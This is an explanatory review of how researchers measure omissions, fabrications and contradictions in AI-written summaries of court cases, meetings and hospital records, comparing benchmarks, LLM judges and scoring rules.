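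Most law offices have no expert summary to compare a draft with, so they would need to build the checklist from the file itself, much as the best omission checkers for medical notes do. Dou and colleagues built an agent to do this, which searches and reads the documents with six software tools. Its best version, which uses a separate agent to look for each item, scored 43.5 against the experts' checklists. GPT-4.1 scored 46.9 by reading everything but used more tokens, and the piece-by-piece method scored 38.8. All three would be too unreliable to supply the only checklist for a new case.

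### Legal studies that separate the errors

*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) distinguishes missing facts from misstated ones. It uses 1,049 Canadian legal opinions in which annotators marked the sentences that state an issue, a reason or a conclusion. These key sentences make up under 8% of the opinions but about two thirds of the human-written summaries. An LLM splits each key sentence into facts, and a judge labels each fact as covered, missing or misrepresented. A sentence's score is the share of its facts that the summary covers correctly, and the summary's score is the average over the key sentences.

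Eight small open models scored between 0.54 and 0.73, compared with 0.98 for the human-written summaries. The models did worse when the key sentences were spread thinly through a document, and where those sentences appeared also affected the scores. This supports the idea that scattered information is easy to lose, though current large models may lose less of it. ARC starts from facts in the opinion, so it can't detect a fabrication.

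*TriBench-Ko* (2026) scores hallucination and omission separately but tests a different skill. Models read Korean court decisions and other case documents, then judge whether a prepared statement, such as a summary, is true or false. Some false summaries contain an invented fact or citation, and others lack a legally essential element. Across summarization and three other tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.933 on hallucination and 0.533 on omission. Random guessing would score roughly 0.5.

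In one case, the Korean Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the mental capacity to make it. Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that gave the right outcome but left out the evidence of incapacity and the court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. A reader could not have told from the summary that these were missing.

The result agrees with Fox and colleagues' finding that LLM judges are poor at detecting omissions in medical notes. However, an incomplete summary may contain nothing untrue, so "true" is a reasonable answer. The models could also write at most 64 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

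Human evaluations may also combine different kinds of error in one rating. In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), a study of Indian court judgments, law experts rate how well a summary preserves important information and separately rate its factual consistency. The factual consistency rating covers inaccuracies, contradictions and hallucinations together.

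### Results from 2026 models

GAVEL tested models from 2025, and its project page lists no scores for newer ones. The closest recent evidence comes from a test of general legal work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced this test in May. Harvey sells AI tools to law firms. Each task gives an agent a folder of documents and a short instruction, such as reviewing a company's contracts before a takeover and writing a memo about the risks. Experts wrote an average of about 60 pass-or-fail criteria per task.

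Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results from November on 120 private tasks. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks, because passing a task requires meeting every criterion. If the private tasks also have about 60 criteria each, the model missed an average of about two per task. If those misses were independent, only about 10% of tasks would pass (0.963^60), so they must be concentrated in some tasks.

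The 96.3% can't be compared with GAVEL's 55.3% recall, because these agents write longer documents for a specific purpose and are graded on formatting as well as facts. Gemini 4 Argon also used an average of 6.9 million tokens and 29 minutes per task, whereas GAVEL's models read each file once and wrote a short summary. The newer results show that agents can now find and use most of what a lawyer asks for in a large set of documents. They don't show how many of the remaining failures are omissions, and grading against criteria like these can miss invented content.

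### Helping lawyers check deposition summaries

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a tool for checking summaries by hand. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before trial, and its transcript can run to hundreds of pages. One LLM lists the facts in the transcript with page and line numbers, and a second LLM labels each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary.

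A lawyer can use the tool to choose between two summaries or to correct one. When comparing two, the lawyer sees them side by side, with shared facts in one color and facts found in only one summary in other colors. The tool also lists facts that neither contains. When correcting a single summary, the lawyer sees missing and partly covered facts, possible factual errors and weak citations next to the transcript. In one example, a summary mentions a "life insurance policy" worth $10 million, but the cited passage supports only the amount. The tool marks the citation as insufficient, and the lawyer decides what to change.

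Farzi and colleagues set up the tool with nine public transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines. They present it as a demonstration and report no trial with lawyers, so nobody knows whether users would find more errors, work faster or accept wrong suggestions. They cite earlier research in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and shortened their editing time, but greater trust and faster editing don't mean that the edited summaries had fewer errors. In the trial of CARE's flags on medical summaries, clinicians found more omissions, but their edited summaries were no more complete.

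The list of missing facts could also be very long, because the tool tries to extract every self-contained fact from the testimony. Farzi and colleagues plan to let users mark facts as vital, which would help, but someone would still have to decide which facts are vital.

### A missed deadline and a missed name

None of these legal evaluations weights an error by its consequences for the case. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) found the same gap in legal AI research more broadly, where existing studies measure how often particular tools fail but "do not grade severity or measure detectability". Some medical studies, including the one by Fox and colleagues, do grade severity.

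Suppose an expert's summary has 50 checklist values and seven other facts, and the model's summary omits one defendant's name. Under GAVEL's formula, that omission lowers checklist recall by 2 points. The checklist makes up about 89% of the content score, so the content score falls by about 1.8 points.

Now suppose the summary omits the deadline for filing an appeal instead. The checklist covers filed appeals but has no item for future deadlines, so the deadline would probably count among the seven other facts. Omitting one of the seven lowers recall by 14 points on a score with a weight of about 11%, which lowers the overall score by about 1.6 points. If the expert didn't mention the deadline, omitting it doesn't lower the score.

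A lawyer who relies on the summary could miss the deadline, and the client could lose the right to appeal. The missing defendant may be one of thirty officials named on the first page of the complaint. Dou and Xu note on *Gavel*, the study's project page, that many models tend to omit the names of people and organizations. This often does little harm, but if a law firm uses the summary to check whether it already represents someone on the other side, a missing name could hide a conflict of interest.

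Harvey's benchmark includes deadlines among its criteria, but failing any one criterion fails the whole task, whether it concerns a deadline or a formatting choice. Grupen and colleagues defend this strict pass mark by arguing that a report that covers only eight of ten risks is materially incomplete. The criteria for the takeover memo include severity ratings, but these apply to the risks in the contracts, not to the agent's mistakes.

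Court rules also focus on invented content. Williams describes a model rule that New York judges may adopt, which requires anyone filing AI-assisted documents to review them carefully and ensure that they contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a legal database, but Williams argues that finding an omission means redoing the work the tool was supposed to do, and gives the example of AI-written filings that leave out appeal-court decisions the judge must follow.

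## Scoring summaries of meetings

People read meeting summaries to find out what the group decided and who has to do what. Suppose colleagues are planning a product launch. They agree on 3 March, then move the date to 17 March because a supplier is running late. Priya agrees to check the supplier's contract by Friday. Ben says "maybe we should offer a discount", but nobody pursues the idea. An AI summary gives the launch date as 3 March, assigns the contract to Ben and lists the discount as agreed.

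The date and the name are contradictions. The discount is a fabrication, because the transcript contains a suggestion but no decision. All three claims reuse material that somebody mentioned, so a checker that looks for similar text could easily pass them.

Omissions are hard to define because there is no standard list of what minutes must contain. *What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on meeting summaries and finds several reasons for this. Important points are sparse and unevenly spread, participants rely on context they never state, and different kinds of meetings need different summaries.

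### Who said it, and how firmly

To assign a task to the right person, a system has to know who is speaking. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 238 synthetic meetings. The researchers work for Otter.ai, which sells a meeting notetaker. A system built on OpenAI models scored 0.485 out of 1 for naming the right person from audio alone, and 0.690 when it also had voice samples, staff lists, slides and emails. In one example, it wrote "Bevan" from the audio alone, "Devin" once it had its own notes on earlier meetings, and the correct "Devon Ashby" only with the full context. An LLM judge's rating of the summaries' faithfulness rose only from 3.10 to 3.40 out of 5.

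Some of these errors arise before the model writes a summary. If the transcription software puts Priya's agreement to do a task under Ben's name, a summary that assigns the task to Ben will match the transcript, and a checker that relies on the transcript will miss the error.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find errors in a related task, answering questions about meetings. It collected 1,049 failures from three OpenAI models. The largest group, 27.3%, was "overconfident paraphrase", and 16.0% named the wrong speaker. The strongest model, GPT-5.2-chat, was also prone to inventing action items. Because the search deliberately looked for failures, these percentages do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

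Developers can give a judge a checklist of problems to look for. The one in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) covers whether a summary attributes every statement and task to the right person, and whether it presents suggestions or tentative plans as firm decisions. Changing such a checklist can make a judge reject good summaries. One round of changes cut the share of consistent summaries that passed from 78.4% to 54.9%.

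### An evaluation of 114 meetings

*Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, April 2026) describes how three Cisco researchers evaluate summaries for the company's Webex products. They used 58 White House press briefings, 34 city council meetings and 22 private company meetings. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 summarized them with the same prompts, producing 340 of the expected 342 summaries.

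The system builds an answer key for each meeting in four steps:

1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each draft a structured list of the meeting's topics, points and decisions.
2. The system matches the two drafts.
3. It reviews the items that appear in only one draft and those where the match is uncertain.
4. It merges the results into one list.

People then reviewed the answer keys for the 22 company meetings. The other keys came from the automated process, with only an optional automatic audit. For the average council meeting, the two drafts fully agreed on about 16 items, and another 13 or 14 appeared in only one draft. The review step kept nearly all of the items found in only one draft. Even two strong models therefore differed a good deal on what to include, and a point that both missed would probably be missing from the answer key too.

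GPT-5 first splits each summary into claims. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 then separately judge whether the answer key supports each claim and whether the summary covers each point in the key. The totals below combine both judges and all three models, so they can count the same error twice.

| Judges' label | Count |
|---|---|
| Claim unsupported by the answer key | 5,619 |
| Fabricated fact | 3,224 |
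| Factual error | 537 |
| Changed certainty | 131 |
| Contradiction of the answer key | 114 |
| Changed nature | 113 |
| Point in the answer key missing from the summary | 2,200 |

The first number includes claims that may well be true. The judges compare a summary with the answer key, not the transcript, so any true detail missing from the key counts against the model, as in GAVEL's scoring of court summaries. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "fabricated" claims may be such details.

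The press briefings show how much this could matter. They account for 4,379 of the 5,619 unsupported claims. Their summaries contained about 1.4 claims for every point in the key, compared with just over 1 for the other meetings. Accuracy, the share of claims the judges accepted, was 42% to 47% for the briefings and around 70% for the rest. In one summary of a January 2024 briefing, each judge labeled about 31 of the 48 claims unsupported but none contradictory.

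Zhong and colleagues think the answer keys for the briefings were too coarse, which is plausible, but they did not check the flagged claims against the transcripts. A different automatic judge, which compared each whole summary with the same key, gave the briefings accuracy scores of 0.91 to 0.99, though it may have been too lenient. For the company meetings, where people had reviewed the answer keys, the claim-by-claim judges still rejected nearly 30% of claims.

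The table also does not show that the models invented more than they omitted, because one total counts claims flagged and the other counts points missing. Based on the averages per summary, the two judges together checked about 24,000 claims and 18,000 points. They flagged roughly four in ten claims and found one in eight points missing.

Even these rates are not comparable, because a point can contain several facts. One example in the paper is "The committee approved the extension through June 2026." A summary that leaves out the date still covers this point, so the missing deadline is not counted among the 2,200. A wrong date, however, could add a flagged claim. Gaps in the answer key also raise one total and lower the other. If the key lacks a true fact, a summary that includes it may be marked as making an unsupported claim, while one that omits it is not marked as missing anything.

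This scoring penalizes detail. GPT-5.1 wrote about 40 claims per summary, of which the judges rejected 18, and it missed 1.2 of about 26 points. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 28 claims, of which the judges rejected 12, and it missed 5.3 points. GPT-5.1's lead in coverage was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy between the models were not.

Changed certainty makes up only about 1% of the flagged claims, far below the 27.3% for overconfident paraphrase in the study by Khairy and colleagues. The answer key may explain part of the gap. If the key omits Ben's suggestion of a discount, a judge will probably label "the team agreed a discount" as unsupported rather than as changed certainty. If the models that drafted the key also recorded the suggestion as a decision, the claim will pass.

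### Errors in dialogue summaries

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) sorts summary errors into two levels and had people compare summaries with the original conversations. Dialogue-level errors, such as naming the wrong speaker, concern the speakers and the order of their turns. Within-turn errors concern what a speaker said.

"Changed meaning" belongs to the second level. It covers exaggeration and questions rewritten as statements, so it would include a suggestion that becomes a commitment. It also covers ordinary mistakes, such as "tofu" for "mushroom", so its total does not measure how often summaries make statements sound more certain than they were.

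Llama 3.3 70B summarized 192 short conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Two annotators checked each summary for each type of error, and the researchers settled disagreements. At least one hallucination appeared in 70.3% of the summaries, counting misattribution and changed meaning as hallucinations. At least one whole turn, usually from the middle of the conversation, was missing from 29.7% of the summaries. The share with an omission was 73.4% if any lost detail counted.

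Four models then tried to detect the errors. The table shows their balanced accuracy on whole summaries, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue level** | | | | |
| Turns in the wrong order | 78.4% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 54.4% |
| Missed turn | 82.9% | 60.3% | 64.3% | 54.8% |
| Wrong speaker | 70.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 58.7% |
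| A speaker's statement presented as fact | 78.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 57.4% |
| **Within a turn** | | | | |
| Details wrongly linked | 68.8% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| Invented remark | 62.8% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 50.0% |
| Added explanation | 72.9% | 73.2% | 63.6% | 63.5% |

The fifth dialogue-level error, assuming something about a speaker's identity such as their gender, never occurred. The researchers did not test the models on details lost within a turn.

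All four models scored close to chance on changed meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suggest that the models tolerate changes in wording that the annotators, who were fairly strict, did not. The low scores may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what counts as an error.

The results for wrong speakers may be too optimistic for meetings, because these conversations had only two participants, labeled "Human" and "Assistant". GPT-5 scored well on missed turns, although judges were poor at finding omissions in medical notes. The way the models checked each turn separately may explain the difference, since the better omission checkers similarly go through a list of facts.

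### Automatic scores that reward errors

Before LLM judges became common, researchers usually scored meeting summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Suppose the human summary has "Priya will check the supplier's contract by Friday". If the AI's version replaces "Priya" with "Ben", seven of the eight words still match. In a correct paraphrase, "The contract review falls to Priya, due Friday", only four of the eight words match. ROUGE would give a higher score to the version that assigns the task to the wrong person.

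Kirstein and colleagues compared ten automatic scores with human annotations of 35 meeting summaries. In about a third of the pairings between a score and an error type, the score was insensitive to the error or even rose with it. The simplest form of ROUGE tended to fall when summaries lacked information (correlation −0.40) but barely changed with hallucinations (0.05) or wrong speakers (−0.07). Scores from QuestEval, a tool intended to test factual accuracy, tended to rise as hallucinations became more serious (0.34). These correlations are imprecise because they come from 35 summaries by one older model.

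The paper also reports that perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, rewards wrong references (correlation 0.44). But lower perplexity is better, so a positive correlation would mean that perplexity penalizes these errors, unless the researchers reversed the scale.

### Extracting facts before writing

*Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a later system, FRAME, that changes how the model writes the summary. GPT-4o first extracts facts from the transcript, each with the context needed to understand it. It then checks the facts and rates their relevance from 1 to 10, with decisions rated 9 or 10. It keeps about 40% of the facts, arranges them in an outline and writes the summary from it.

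The researchers tested FRAME on 50 meetings from QMSum, a collection of real transcripts, and 50 from FAME, a synthetic set. They graded the summaries with MESA, an LLM judge that rates each type of error from 0 (none) to 5 (severe). The table gives median ratings, along with ROUGE scores out of 100.

| | QMSum: GPT-4o alone | QMSum: FRAME | FAME: GPT-4o alone | FAME: FRAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
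| Hallucination (lower is better) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Omission (lower is better) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| ROUGE-1 (higher is better) | 37.7 | 22.9 | 39.7 | 20.1 |

ROUGE scores fell sharply while MESA's ratings improved. ROUGE is a poor measure here, partly because FRAME organizes summaries by theme, so their structure differs from that of the human-written summaries.

MESA is more reliable for omissions than for hallucinations. *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024) compared its scores with human ratings of error severity and found rank correlations of at most 0.58 for omissions and 0.26 for hallucinations, where 1 is perfect agreement. The evidence that FRAME reduces omissions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces hallucinations. GPT-4o wrote the summaries and also graded them. People rated only the version of FRAME that tailors summaries to a particular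 reader, and they compared it with other tailoring methods, not with GPT-4o's ordinary summaries.

Splitting the work into separate steps seems to matter more than the fact check. Only 8 of 150 extracted facts needed correction, and removing the check made no measurable difference with GPT-4o. When the researchers merged steps, the omission rating rose to 4 in all three versions they tried.

FRAME also instructs the model to discard hedged statements such as "Maybe we should...". This would keep Ben's discount from being reported as a decision, but it could remove a tentative warning or an unresolved question that an absent colleague needs to know about.

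### A wrongly assigned task and a dropped pleasantry

None of these studies weights errors by their consequences. If the summary gives Priya's task to Ben, the contract may go unchecked, while leaving out a remark about the weather would do no harm. The Cisco answer key would probably omit the weather, but every point it includes counts equally. Ramnath and colleagues exclude greetings, but their strictest measure counts any other lost detail as an omission.

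MESA comes closest to weighing errors by their consequences, because it rates the severity of each error and weights types of error differently. Omissions and hallucinations have a weight of 1.1 and repetition 0.9, so at the same severity and confidence, an omission counts only 22% more than a repetition. The severity rating can distinguish a missing deadline from a missing pleasantry, but it measures damage to the summary's quality, not what might happen to someone who relies on it. Khairy and colleagues call 27% of the failures they found for GPT-5.2-chat "severe", but they mean a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 for faithfulness or completeness.

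Porada and colleagues do not weight errors either, but they report the accuracy of task assignments separately. A company that uses summaries to hand out work could set a minimum for that score, however good the rest of the summary is.

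## Checking for contradictions

In the hospital stay example, "warfarin continued" conflicts with the chart, so a checker can find the error by comparing the two. If the summary also lists warfarin as stopped elsewhere, a checker can find that conflict by reading the summary alone. If a note from day 6 still lists warfarin because someone copied the entry from day 3, the chart contradicts itself, and a summary can match part of the chart and still be wrong.

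### When the summary conflicts with the record

A check for invented content can also find contradictions if the judge has three labels: supported, contradicted and not mentioned. For each claim:

1. Search the record for passages on the same subject, including ones that would rule the claim out. For "warfarin continued", this means looking for orders to stop or withhold the drug.
2. If a passage conflicts with the claim, label the claim contradicted and quote the passage.
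3. If a passage backs the claim and none conflicts with it, label it supported.
4. If the search finds neither, label it not mentioned.

If one passage backs the claim and another conflicts with it, the record disagrees with itself, and someone has to settle that first.

*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker of this kind for discharge summaries. It links each patient's diagnoses, drugs and test results in a graph, retrieves the part relevant to each sentence, and grades the sentence from E1 (strong support) to E4 (contradiction). Six types of error count as conflicts with the record: wrong diagnoses, drugs, test results, times and vital signs, and reversed negatives, such as "history of diabetes" in place of "no history of diabetes". A seventh type, invented events, gets E3 (no support). VeriFact, by contrast, uses "not supported" for both contradictions and partly supported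 claims.

The researchers tested CuraView on real accounts of hospital stays in which a model had planted errors. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen3-14B caught 90.9% of the contradictions, compared with 43.0% without fine-tuning. Of the fine-tuned version's E4 grades, 76.5% were correct.

CuraView was much worse at identifying the type of error. F1 was 0.63 for wrong times, 0.15 for reversed negatives and 0.11 for inventions. Inventions made up less than 5% of the planted errors in the training data (188 of 4,042), which may explain the lowest score.

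Ye and colleagues ran CuraView on real summaries of 25 patients, written by Meditron-7B, an older medical model. CuraView flagged 45 of the 154 sentences and labeled 38 of those 45 as inventions. No clinician checked the flags, and CuraView handled the "invention" label worst, so the true balance between inventions and contradictions could be quite different.

One of the paper's examples shows how easily a missing record can be mistaken for a contradiction. A planted error added a past heart attack to a patient's history, and CuraView graded it as a contradiction, citing "Cardiac history: No records". But a lack of records does not rule out a heart attack. Before the error was planted, the original sentence did say "No cardiac disease history", and a checker should quote an explicit denial like that before it calls a claim contradicted.

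Other studies disagree about which error is more common. According to the labeling guide given to annotators in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), most errors are unsupported facts. But *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* counted more contradictions than unsupported assertions, both in the AI's summaries (43 versus 31) and in the clinicians' (112 versus 54). Its evaluator checked 72 fixed fields, so it could easily catch a wrong value but would miss an invention on a subject with no field. The Cisco meeting study, which started from the claims in the summaries, found far more fabrications than contradictions.

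People also find the labels hard to apply. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had about 20 readers judge whether each of 120 short hotel descriptions written by a language model contained a hallucination, a contradiction, both or neither. The readers often disagreed about whether there was a hallucination at all. In a second test, other workers marked the faulty words and labeled them non-checkable, misleading or incorrect. Agreement between two groups of workers on which words were faulty was low, with F1 scores of 0.28 on shorter source texts and 0.34 on longer ones. Requiring the same label too cut these scores to 0.11 and 0.20, so even where both groups marked the same words, they chose the same label only about 37% to 59% of the time.

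Only 24% of these workers passed the attention checks, and experts found no error in 32 of 60 passages the workers had marked. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked true statements as errors when they could not quickly find them in the source. Reviewers of a long chart could likewise label a statement "not mentioned" because they missed it in the chart. Trained clinicians might agree more often, but the hotel study cannot show that.

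Some checkers detect contradictions but don't label them as contradictions. The one in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) has separate tests for negation, timing and states that cannot occur together, but it gives the same label, "Not Supported", to a claim that fails any of them. Recording which test failed would take almost no extra work.

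### Counting a wrong statement once

The summary says "warfarin continued", but the chart shows that doctors stopped it. This one error can be logged three times. A check for contradictions logs it because the claim conflicts with the chart. A judge that can only label claims as supported or unsupported logs it as unsupported, which many studies would report as a hallucination. A check against the answer key logs an omission because the summary doesn't say that doctors stopped warfarin. The summary has five errors (one contradiction, one fabrication and three omissions), but the log would show seven.

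The following rule counts each error once:

1. Match claims to facts in the answer key by subject and attribute, even if they disagree. "Warfarin continued" matches "doctors stopped warfarin on day 4" because both give the status of warfarin.
2. If a matched claim and fact conflict, log one contradiction and remove both from the remaining checks.
3. Check the other claims against the record. Log those that conflict with it as contradictions and those it does not mention as fabrications.
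4. Log the key facts that still have no match as omissions.

A warfarin error that the summary repeats in three places still counts as one contradiction. The rule should also apply to each claim rather than each sentence. CuraView's grading formula tests for conflict first, so a sentence with both the warfarin error and the invented allergy would get one E4, and the grade would not show the allergy.

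The NICU study, by contrast, may have counted one wrong field as several errors, unless the researchers merged the results. It scored each field on five quality dimensions, including accuracy, completeness and non-hallucination, and classified a failure for every score below 1.

The rule changes the error log but not F1, which still counts each contradiction twice. Suppose that a summary has *C* correct claims, *X* contradictions of key facts, *F* fabrications and *O* omissions. Then

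F1 = 2C / (2C + 2X + F + O) = 12 / (12 + 2 + 1 + 3) = 0.67

With equal weights for all three errors, the score would be 12/17, or 0.71. The double weight is defensible, because a reader who believes the warfarin claim both lacks the true fact and has a false one. But the formula fixes that weight, and a hospital might want to choose its own.

### When the summary contradicts itself

A summary that misstates the record can also contradict itself. In the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, the note that attributed a grandmother's breast cancer to the patient's mother also contradicted its own history section. People contradict themselves too. The abstract of the NICU study reports a better score for avoiding hallucination for the AI's summaries than for the clinicians' (0.95 against 0.78), but its discussion reports a lower one (0.692 against 0.738). A reader can notice the conflict without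 seeing the data, but can't tell from those two passages which figures are right.

The obvious check compares every pair of claims. A summary with 60 claims has

60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs

Nearly all of these pairs are about unrelated things. If a judge wrongly flagged just 1% of them, it would raise about 18 false alarms per summary.

Grouping the claims first avoids most of this work. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe a method for collections of documents that a summary checker could adapt:

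1. Rewrite each claim as a subject, an attribute and a value, with a date if there is one, such as "warfarin, status, stopped, day 4".
2. Group the claims that share a subject and an attribute.
3. Where the values in a group differ, ask a judge whether both can be true.

If the 60 claims fall into 20 groups of three, the judge has at most 60 pairs to consider.

The third step is an addition to González and Díaz's program, which treats any two different values as a conflict and so would flag a patient who takes both omeprazole and a painkiller. The program also compares only claims from different documents, so a summary checker would have to treat each sentence as its own document. Because it ignores only differences in capital letters and accents, it would put claims about "Spain" and "Kingdom of Spain" in separate groups and miss any conflict between them.

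Grouping also misses conflicts between different attributes, such as "her stomach bled on day 4" and "she had no complications". A model can look for these by reading the whole summary at once. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 891 documents averaging about 38 sentences, 449 of which had one sentence that was inconsistent with the rest. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B to point out inconsistent sentences, removed those sentences, and asked again until the model found no more. Finally, they asked the model to drop any false alarms.

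This method was arguably the best of the four compared at locating inconsistent sentences. None of the four was clearly best at deciding whether a document contained an inconsistency at all. Repeating the question can't help with that decision, because the process stops as soon as the model finds nothing. The documents were not AI summaries and the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would check a discharge summary.

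Nobody seems to know how often AI summaries contradict themselves. None of the medical, legal and meeting evaluations described so far reports a count. The AIM-HEALTH protocol includes a plan to record discrepancies between sections, but it has no results yet. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a nine-item rating form for AI summaries of patient charts. Its developers removed the "Consistent" item from an older form because they thought other items covered it. A summary that contradicts itself might therefore lose points for accuracy or clarity, but the score would not show that a contradiction was the reason.

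Studies that assess internal consistency often use ratings. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians rated notes from 97 visits on whether any part ignored or contradicted another. Notes by the AI scribe Suki averaged 4.31 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for notes that physicians wrote from the same recordings (p = 0.004). An average of 4.31 could mean that a few notes had serious contradictions or that many had small ones.

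Actual counts of contradictions come from other kinds of text. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in 25 answers to medical background questions and found few. At least one of those they counted is doubtful, because both statements can be true. The answer called a dental treatment valuable for stopping existing cavities and later said it could become a significant addition if it proved to prevent new ones.

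In *TVIR*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge count contradictions within long research reports and convert the count to a consistency score out of 100. Nine systems scored between 76 and 92, and the system with the best overall result had the lowest consistency score. That system writes its reports section by section, as some chart summarizers do, which might make contradictions more likely, but the study did not test this.

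### When the record contradicts itself

Conflicting statements are common in hospital records. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, compared the copied text in 173 intensive-care notes with orders, drug records and test reports. They found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Most were omissions, but 143 contradicted what had been done and 58 described a situation that had since changed, an average of more than one conflict per note. According to one note, doctors were withholding the drug quetiapine, but the patient was still receiving it. The figures come from a single reviewer at one hospital, and patients' circumstances change faster in intensive care than on most wards.

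Conflicts also occur in coded data. *Data Quality–Driven Improvement in Health Care*, a literature review, cites an analysis in which some patients in one hospital system had codes for both type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

A model that reads such a record has to choose one version or report both. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), a study of tools that extract data from patient notes, lists large numbers of conflicting answers from different notes as an unresolved problem. A checker that treats every statement in the chart as true, as VeriFact does, can approve either version.

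Counting how often each version appears is a poor way to choose, because clinicians copy so much outdated text forward. A better procedure uses dates:

1. Collect every statement on the same subject and attribute. If software removes duplicates first, it should keep facts that conflict or have different dates, as the instructions in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) require.
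2. Date each statement by when it was first written. If the note from day 6 repeats the drug list from day 3 word for word, the list belongs to day 3.
3. Put the statements in order and look for an event that explains the difference, such as an order to stop a drug. Where possible, check a direct source, such as the log of doses given.
4. Decide whether the difference is a change, a correction or an unresolved conflict.

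An older statement can be more reliable than a newer one. The system in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) gives less weight to a two-year-old medication list but full weight to an old allergy entry, because allergies tend to last. If the latest admission form has "no known allergies" and a form from ten years ago records a severe reaction to penicillin, the summary should not simply follow the latest form.

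What the summary should include depends on the result of the fourth step:

| What the dated statements show | Example | What the summary should include |
|---|---|---|
| A change | She took warfarin until doctors stopped it on day 4 | The current state, and the change if the reader needs it |
| A correction | A clinician proposes a thumb splint, then chooses a wrist brace | The corrected version only |
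| An unresolved conflict | One form records a penicillin allergy and another denies any allergy | Both versions with their dates, if the difference could affect a decision |

The same distinctions determine how to score an error. A summary that gives information that was later updated or corrected contradicts the record, even though it matches an old note. If the conflict is unresolved and the summary gives only one version, that version has support, so the error is omitting the other. If the summary gives both versions without saying that they conflict, it has one internal contradiction. The reviewer should mark this as inherited from the record, because the hospital also needs to correct the chart.

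## Setting the reviewer's standard and reading published error rates

In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in AI-written clinical notes. When Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes in August 2026, omissions made up only 23% of errors, a smaller share than either wrong or added content. The audits covered different products and consultations, and their reviewers also used different standards for what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues found that changing the standard could more than triple the share of the same notes judged to contain an error.

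### Three scribes and 142 consultations

The researchers, who work for the evaluation company Composo, ran the same 142 consultations through three products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. They took 102 of the consultations from two public collections of mock visits and wrote the other 40 themselves. Scribe A wrote each note in two formats, which brought the total to 565.

AI models then looked for errors in three steps:

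1. Claude Opus 5 checked every note against its transcript twelve times. Eleven of these passes each looked for one type of error, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated the candidates' importance. The researchers dropped those it rated low, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately reviewed each remaining candidate, with instructions to reject it if the note was at all defensible. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. This panel upheld 618 candidates.

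At least one upheld error appeared in 177 of the notes (31.3%). The count of 618 errors is inflated because a mistake found on several passes is counted each time. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. The repeats do not affect the share of notes with at least one error.

The rates for the three products were 21%, 40% and 42%, but the researchers advise against ranking the products. Scribe A received written transcripts, while the other two worked from audio recordings. None of the products had access to a patient record. Excluding the invented identities and dates, some of which a record would have prevented, lowers the overall rate to 24.8%.

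### What the scribes got wrong

Of the 618 upheld errors, 33.5% were wrong output, 29.3% additions, 23.1% omissions and 7.4% misplaced text. The rest did not fit the classification.

Scribes B and C added physical examinations to their notes of telephone calls. In one call the clinician said an examination was impossible, yet the note has an examination section describing the rash. The scribes also filled gaps in the audio. One note calls a patient whose name was inaudible "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording lost the patient's answer about allergies, and the note lists an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

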